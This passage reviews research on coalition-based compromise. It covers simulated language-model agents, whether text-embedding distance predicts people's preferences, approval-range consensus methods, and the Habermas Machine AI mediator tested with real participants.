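(The paper's discussion credits the second prompt with the fewest rounds, but its own figures favour the first.)

Most of the improvement comes from combining the two positions, since choosing among ten candidates saves only another two or three rounds. Random sentences are also a weak comparison. A better test would offer one coalition the other's existing sentence (the follow move) and measure how much a new compromise improves on it.

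The task was probably easy, since one model wrote every ideal sentence in answer to the same question about how to deal with global warming. Probably none of the agents favored doing nothing. Briman and colleagues got similar patterns with GPT-3 Davinci and GPT-4o mini, but these are old models too.

The agents were all simulated, and they were unusually willing to move. They compared each compromise with the fixed status quo, even if they already belonged to a coalition with a much better proposal. Briman and colleagues suggest comparing it with the current coalition's proposal instead. If every agent started at its ideal point, that change alone would keep the process from starting, because no compromise could be closer to an agent's ideal point than the point itself. Agents would also need some reason to value a larger coalition.

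### Does distance between texts measure disagreement?

The sentence simulations assume that people prefer texts whose embeddings are closer to their own. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe tested this assumption in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), with data from 1,462 people on three deliberation platforms. They checked whether each person preferred whichever of two statements had an embedding closer to that of something the person had written.

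Four common encoders were right between 57.8 and 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The acceptance rule depends on the same kind of comparison, with one text as the proposal and the other as the status quo. At that accuracy, more than a third of the simulated votes would be wrong.

The encoders often measure similarity in wording instead of opinion. For example, one person argued that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. An encoder rated a nearly identical statement with the opposite opinion as closer to this one than a statement that expressed the same opinion in different words. In 875 tests of this kind, the best of the four encoders was right 48.3 percent of the time and the worst 6.3 percent.

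Accuracy rose to 77.6 percent when Blair, Procaccia and Tambe used people's votes on a topic to find the parts of the embedding that mattered for it. They also compared squared distance with a score much like the directional theory's, which is higher for texts that point the same way as the person's own. The two predicted real preferences about equally well, but on the tests with misleading wording, distance was right 81.1 percent of the time and the directional score 73.3 percent. These results give some support to using ideal points with text, but finding the right space requires real votes.

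In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) also start from votes. The colleagues include Grossi and Talmon, who helped create the original coalition model. The team places statements on a line and looks for the range with the highest total net approval, instead of a single compromise. If five statements, from left to right, have net approval of −1, 3, −1, 2 and −4, the best range covers the middle three, with a total of 4. A statement's position counts more if people often make statements like it, so the method favours common ground on subjects that people discuss. Voters' ranges of approval can be anywhere on the line, whereas under the acceptance rule every range has the status quo at one end.

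### Mediators with real people

Replacing the formula with language models that imitate people would not necessarily make the simulations more realistic. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave simulated agents the initial answers of people in 100 real groups. In the two comparisons designed to treat people and agents most alike, the simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. The task was a logic puzzle, so the gap could differ for political disagreements.

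Better evidence comes from people who used the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* One language model writes possible group statements from the participants' opinions. A second predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

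People endorsed these statements more than ones written by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The predicted vote contributed most to the system's success, which suggests that choosing between candidates can matter more with real opinions than it did in the sentence simulations. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, much as the weighted average does. The statements revised after the critiques gave minorities more than proportional weight.

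These experiments don't test the acceptance rule, because participants compared statements with each other, not with a policy that would stay in force if they failed to agree. A participant might endorse a balanced statement and still vote to keep the status quo.
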